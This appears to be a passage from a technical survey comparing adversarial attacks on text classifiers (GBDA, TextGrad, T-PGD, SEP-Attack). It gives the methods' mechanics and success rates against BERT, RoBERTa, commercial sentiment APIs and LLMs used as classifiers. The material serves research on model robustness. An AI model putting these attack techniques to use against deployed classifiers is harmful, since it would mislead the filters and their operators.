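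These probabilities can change gradually even though the tokens cannot. But drawing a token from them is a jump, and the gradient cannot pass through it. GBDA therefore replaces the draw with a random mixture, using a technique called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

Each $g_{i,j}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the mixture spreads over the tokens.

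Suppose the entries for "dull", "slow" and "drab" are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the noise is −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, the sums are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.1. At $T=1$ the mixture is 35% "dull", 58% "slow" and 7% "drab". At $T=0.1$ the mixture is over 99% "slow", which is almost an ordinary token. Over many draws of the noise, "slow" has the largest weight 24% of the time, which is exactly its original probability.

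GBDA feeds the network the corresponding mixture of embeddings and computes a gradient for $\Theta$. It uses this gradient to lower a loss that reaches zero only when a wrong class scores higher than the right one by a set margin. Two further terms penalise text to which a language model assigns low probability and text that differs in meaning from the original. The attack takes 100 steps with ten random mixtures each, so it computes about 1,000 gradients per text, compared with 210 per image for variance tuning.

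When the optimisation ends, the attacker draws whole tokens from the final probabilities and converts them to text. The classifier's tokeniser may split that text into different tokens. In one case, the tokens "jui" and "cy" formed "juicy", which the tokeniser split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of tokens.

They tested transfer by optimising the distributions on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and trying the resulting sentences on BERT. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. Yelp and IMDB are collections of reviews.

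| Data set | No attack | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1 | 8.8 (107) | 10.6 (213) | 12.6 (357) |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 2.6 (43) | 5.1 (273) | 6.6 (743) |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 8.5 (116) | 11.4 (454) | 13.6 (1,134) |

GBDA did better than the two attacks that query BERT throughout their search, and it needed only BERT's predicted labels, not its confidence scores. But the attacker could try up to 1,000 sentences per text and needed only one to succeed. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of transferring, at least one of 100 would transfer 99.4% of the time. So these results are not comparable with success rates on images, where the attacker submits a single altered copy.

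The averages suggest that successful attacks usually needed far fewer than 1,000 tries. If each failure counts as 1,000 tries, failures contribute 88 to the AG News average of 107, and successful attacks took about 21 tries on average. The same calculation gives 17 for Yelp and 34 for IMDB.

GBDA did less well in later comparisons. When Hou and colleagues limited attacks to a quarter of the words, GBDA succeeded on only 70.3% of AG News texts, even with full access to BERT. In the 2021 tests, also with full access, it had lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News to 2.5%.

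### Are sampled gradients a form of gradient averaging?

GBDA's gradient for one step is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\nabla_\Theta\,\ell\big(e(\tilde\pi^{(k)}),\,y\big),$$

which has the same form as an average over noisy copies of an image. The random mixtures take the place of the copies, and the attack improves an average loss over all the mixtures it could draw. A good solution is a set of similar sentences that mostly fool the surrogate, which is the closest thing text has to a flat maximum.

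The spread of the samples changes during the attack, whereas the noise in variance tuning keeps a fixed width. Guo and colleagues start by setting the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all the others to zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 76% or 98.5%. In a 40-token text, a random draw would initially replace an average of nine tokens under the first setting and fewer than one under the second. From then on, the optimisation determines how far the samples spread.

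GBDA also uses samples for a different purpose than variance tuning does. It needs them to estimate its objective, whereas variance tuning adds them to an attack that already works with one gradient, so researchers can measure what they contribute. Guo and colleagues did not compare different numbers of samples per step, so their results do not show that averaging improves transfer.

TextGrad, the attack by Hou and colleagues, is a closer counterpart. It uses a language model to list candidate tokens for each position, then assigns each position a probability of changing and each candidate a probability of being the replacement. At every step it draws 20 sentences from these probabilities, computes a gradient for each, and updates the probabilities using the average gradient. Each gradient therefore comes from a sentence of real tokens, whereas GBDA computes its gradients at mixtures of tokens.

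Averaging reduces the gradient's variance, as it does with images. With full access to BERT, TextGrad succeeded on 74.5% of AG News texts, while a word-by-word search through the same candidates succeeded on 60.4%. So gradients can be useful on text when the attack samples whole tokens.

TextGrad's loss falls to zero as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, so minimizing it does not push the attack any further. Image attacks keep raising the loss for all ten steps, and GBDA continues until the wrong class leads by a set margin. A sentence that only just fools the surrogate may well fail on another model.

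### Moving embeddings and decoding them into words

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, tried to bring image attacks to text more directly. Their attack, T-PGD, applies projected gradient descent to the token embeddings of a surrogate BERT:

1. Mask one random word, convert the text to embeddings, and add a little random noise.
2. Pass the embeddings through some of BERT's layers, and use its word-prediction layer to turn the result back into text.
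3. If this text is new and closer in meaning to the original than earlier attempts, try it on the victim.
4. Otherwise, or if the attempt fails, take a small step along the surrogate's gradient and decode again.

The attack always continues from the moved embeddings, even if the decoder still returns the original words, so small steps can add up until the decoder outputs a different word. The loss also rewards accurate reconstruction of the original text, to keep the attack from simply changing the meaning.

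The gradient's direction matters a lot. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise of the same size, success against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. The 97.0% depends on access to BERT's outputs, because the attack tries new sentences until one fools the model. The researchers also took sentences that had already fooled BERT and tested them unchanged on RoBERTa, a similar model. The table compares success rates (%) in the two settings.

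| Attack | Queries RoBERTa during the attack | Fixed sentences made on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 93.5 | 11.0 |
| TextFooler | 87.3 | 18.0 |
| PWWS | 77.0 | 28.2 |
| Particle swarm | 85.5 | 44.7 |
| T-PGD | 94.8 | 45.3 |

When T-PGD cannot query RoBERTa, the victim model, its success rate falls by half. The rate then differs by 0.6 points from that of particle swarm, which uses no gradients, and a difference that small on 1,000 sentences could easily be chance. Without queries, BERT-Attack also drops from second-best to worst.

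Some of these successes may not be classifier errors, because the attack may have changed the sentiment that human readers see in the sentence. Three people labelled 100 original sentences, 100 from T-PGD and 100 from BERT-Attack as positive or negative. They agreed with the original labels 92% of the time on unaltered sentences, 68% on T-PGD's and 48% on BERT-Attack's; guessing would give 50%.

Yuan and colleagues wrote that other image attacks could run in the same framework, but they tried only projected gradient descent. Nobody appears to have published a direct adaptation of Admix or variance tuning to text classifiers. An attacker could average gradients over noisy or mixed embeddings in this framework, but that would help only if it led the decoder to choose better words.

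The ingredients appear separately in work on text. GBDA's optimiser, Adam, includes momentum, and T-PGD starts from random noise, but neither paper tests whether its ingredient improves transfer. Mixup has been used on text mainly as a defence, for example in the adversarial training of *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020). In tests by Hou and colleagues, training BERT with a mixup defence lowered TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences only from 82.8% to 81.6%.

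Some image methods change only the surrogate's backward pass. Because these methods do not alter the input, researchers have applied some of them to language models.

### SEP-Attack returns to word substitution

SEP-Attack, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2026, substitutes whole words using several surrogate models and no gradients. To attack BERT, for instance, it uses two other transformers, an LSTM and a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues avoided image methods because of the discreteness and tokenisation of text, but they did not test these reasons, since none of their eight baselines uses a surrogate's gradients.

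The attack generates many random sets of weights for the four surrogates and selects four sets that differ strongly. For each set, it ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring the surrogates' weighted confidence. It then replaces important words with the synonyms that lower this confidence most.

Deleting a word also changes the context of the others, so the ranking can be wrong. SEP-Attack therefore makes too many changes at first, up to a distance of 0.2 from the original text, and then undoes the least useful ones until the distance is at most 0.15. It repeats this ten times for each set of weights, which gives up to 40 candidate sentences, and submits the ten most promising to the victim model.

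The success rates (%) below are for attacks on BERT. MR is a collection of film reviews. "Ensemble" runs TextFooler on several surrogates together, and BBA trains a model on the victim's confidence scores to guide its search.

| Attack | Tries on the victim | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| BBA | 100 | 61.7 | 40.5 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
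| Ensemble | 10 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 37.4 |
| HAWR | 10 | 38.0 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |

SEP-Attack beat the other two transfer attacks by a large margin with the same number of tries. The comparison with query-based attacks is less informative, because a limit of 100 queries often stops them early. In the GBDA paper, TextFooler used an average of 1,134 queries on IMDB and lowered BERT's accuracy to 13.6%. With a limit of 100, it succeeded on only 7.1% of texts.

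The attack also worked on commercial sentiment classifiers. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's, compared with 37.1% for the best baseline, and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 59.8%. When Liu and colleagues used older language models as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), the attack succeeded on 32% to 42% of AG News texts and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews.

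SEP-Attack borrows from image attacks in how it chooses its ten sentences. It looks for candidates in a flat region, where similar sentences also fool the surrogates. To check this, it replaces a few of the changed words with close synonyms and averages the surrogates' confidence over the resulting sentences. It averages outputs instead of gradients, and it uses very few similar sentences, just one by default for a 39-word news item.

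The flatness test made almost no difference. Success against BERT on AG News was 58.4% without neighbours, 58.8% with the default setting and 58.4% with fifteen times as many neighbours. On Yelp it was 93.0% with or without the default number of neighbours. One table in the paper shows a gain of more than six points on Yelp from the whole selection step, but the table gives SEP-Attack's Yelp success rate as 99.1%, which is its rate on IMDB. With the 93.0% that the paper reports elsewhere for Yelp, the gain is 0.3 points.
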